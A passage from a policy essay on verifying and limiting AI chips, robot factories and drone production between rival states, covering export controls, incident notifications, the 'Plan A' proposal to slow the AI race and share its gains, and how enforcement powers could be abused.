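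In two months, a government could demand a closer inspection, make the evidence public and stop shipments of parts. It could not finish converting a plant of its own in that time, but if it started at once and worked as fast as the violator, it would finish only three months later, assuming visits every two months and a month to decide. On Denain and Rivière's figures, a very large plant could make about 500,000 humanoids a year, so a three-month lead would give the violator at most 125,000 extra robots. Converting the same number of plants in response could therefore be enough if the violation involved one or two, and would be much less dangerous than bombing them. If the violator converted 20 plants at once, its lead could be up to 2.5 million robots.

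Monitoring orders for parts could give a clearer warning. A plant that made 500,000 humanoids a year would need the world's entire current output of planetary reducers. Inspectors at a few gear makers would notice an order of that size, perhaps before the plant was ready. The method would become less reliable as gear production grew and more civilian factories placed large orders.

Neither method would work well for drones, which don't need such gears and can be built in ordinary workshops. Tracking explosives and fuses would work better, though armies also buy them for shells.

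### Export controls on chips, robots and AI

A state can impose export controls without its rival's agreement. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and because only a few companies can make such chips, it is hard for buyers there to find another supplier. Baker and colleagues point out that the restrictions also block harmless uses. If sellers could verify what customers did with the chips, governments could allow more civilian sales.

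Robot parts are a less promising target for American controls. CSET lists a robot's main systems as its structure, actuators, power supply, computers and sensors. The actuators contain precision gears, which are scarce. China has a growing gear industry, so it is better placed than the United States to delay a rival's robot factories by withholding gears. The delay would last until other countries built their own gear plants.

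The United States has also restricted imports through a ban on Chinese robots by the Federal Communications Commission, its communications regulator. In August, a Fortune (2026) commentary on the ban argued that defence readiness increasingly depends on industrial capacity. An import ban may protect American robot makers, but it would not stop China from using its robots to build its own industry.

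China proposed broad export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 23 AI, 12 solar and five biomedical technologies, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. It would ban exports of the core technology in AI agents that serve national defence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the government calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country.

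The draft would do little to keep existing AI models out of foreign weapons laboratories. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not remote access to models in China. It also exempts technology that is already public. If the solar controls prevented rivals from learning to make panels cheaply, they could matter more in an industrial contest, because an automated economy would need enormous amounts of electricity.

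Controls like these can slow a rival, but they can also lengthen the lead of the country that imposes them. They do nothing to assure the rival that the leading country will not use the extra time to arm.

### Notifications and incident reports

Governments that are not ready for inspections could begin by warning each other about activities that might look threatening. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have agreed to give each other at least a day's notice of long-range missile launches. States could do the same for tests of interceptors or submarine-tracking sensors, and could publish how many robots and drones their factories make. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing reports of AI incidents and agreeing on which early warning signs to report.

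Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. Harack and colleagues note that states have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies, even though international rules require it. Reports of robot production would be useful mainly if other states could check them against satellite images, electricity use and sales of parts.

### Slowing the race and sharing the gains

Plan A, set out in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, goes much further than exchanging notices and reports. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to sites both could inspect, and would raise a common ceiling on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Other countries would receive data centres, access to AI and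 part of the wealth it created. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for the plan, put the initial cost of the monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion.

Plan A also covers factories, which most proposals for AI agreements leave out. Participating countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones where the others could monitor it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a rule that would let robot production grow no more than fourfold a year and limit the United States to 80 million robots in 2032. Companies would trade robot permits at about $200,000 each.

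Fourfold yearly growth means doubling every six months, twice as fast as Binder expects the whole economy to grow. The limit looks loose by Epoch's estimates too. The highest humanoid output that Denain and Rivière find plausible for the end of 2030 is 10 million a year. If output reached that level and then doubled every year, the world would have built only about 50 million humanoids by the end of 2032. The rule would therefore restrain only a very fast industrial explosion.

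A common growth limit could still be valuable, because small differences in growth compound. In an example from *Introducing Plan A*, two economies start equal, and one grows by 150% a year while the other grows by 100%. After ten years the first is nine times as large as the second. If both had to grow at the same rate, they would stay equal.

However, the starting shares would be hard to negotiate. The reviewer expects the United States to object if each country's limit depends on how many robots it already has, and sees no obvious formula that would suit both sides. Negotiators would also have to define "robot". If the definition covered humanoids but not automated machine tools, a country could expand its industry with machine tools instead. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement and adding them a year or two later. Leaving them out would make a deal easier to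 reach, and adding them later might be soon enough, since robot factories would take time to build.

Plan A would also require companies to share their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this, arguing that people could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. Sharing would reduce any one developer's lead but would also give weapons laboratories everywhere better models.

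Another approach is to share the gains only after winning. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. This plan is weak because China would have to trust a country that no longer needed its cooperation, and it might prefer to sabotage the United States first.

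The form of the benefits also matters. Harack and colleagues note that a country may think it dangerous to rely on AI that runs abroad, because the owner could cut off access. Chips on the country's own territory would be more dependable, but also easier to use secretly for weapons.

### Enforcement and abuse

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as their relative power changes. The two sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the people who settle disputes. The history of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, supports this objection. Both sides knew how to verify compliance, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

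Plan A tries to deter both sides from leaving the agreement. If it collapsed, each side would be able to destroy the other's computing power, and both would lose their share of the gains. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that a real agreement narrows what the parties can fight over, whereas this one might only give them better information to use in a conflict. This criticism is strongest if the two sides disagree about whether a violation has occurred. But if both can see that neither is close to a decisive lead, better information could make an attack less tempting.

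Threatening to destroy a country's computing power would also do less to stop it once it had built its robots and weapons. It would lose most of its automated researchers, but its factories could keep producing with the chips inside the machines. An agreement would therefore have to limit factories while there were still few of them, when governments would have the least evidence that the limits were necessary.

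Civilian industry would bear much of the burden of inspections. Inspectors looking for weapons would visit car plants, gear makers and drone companies, most of which would have done nothing wrong, and they could steal designs for their own countries' firms. Limiting inspections to the largest plants and a few scarce parts would spare most businesses but leave small drone workshops unwatched.

Governments could also abuse these powers at home. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government hold back every AI company except a favoured one. A government could show the same favouritism when granting robot permits. Chips that block forbidden work would be an especially powerful tool, because whoever controlled the rules could shut down a competitor or political opponent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would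 make abuse harder, but a party that was the violator or its ally could also block a justified shutdown.
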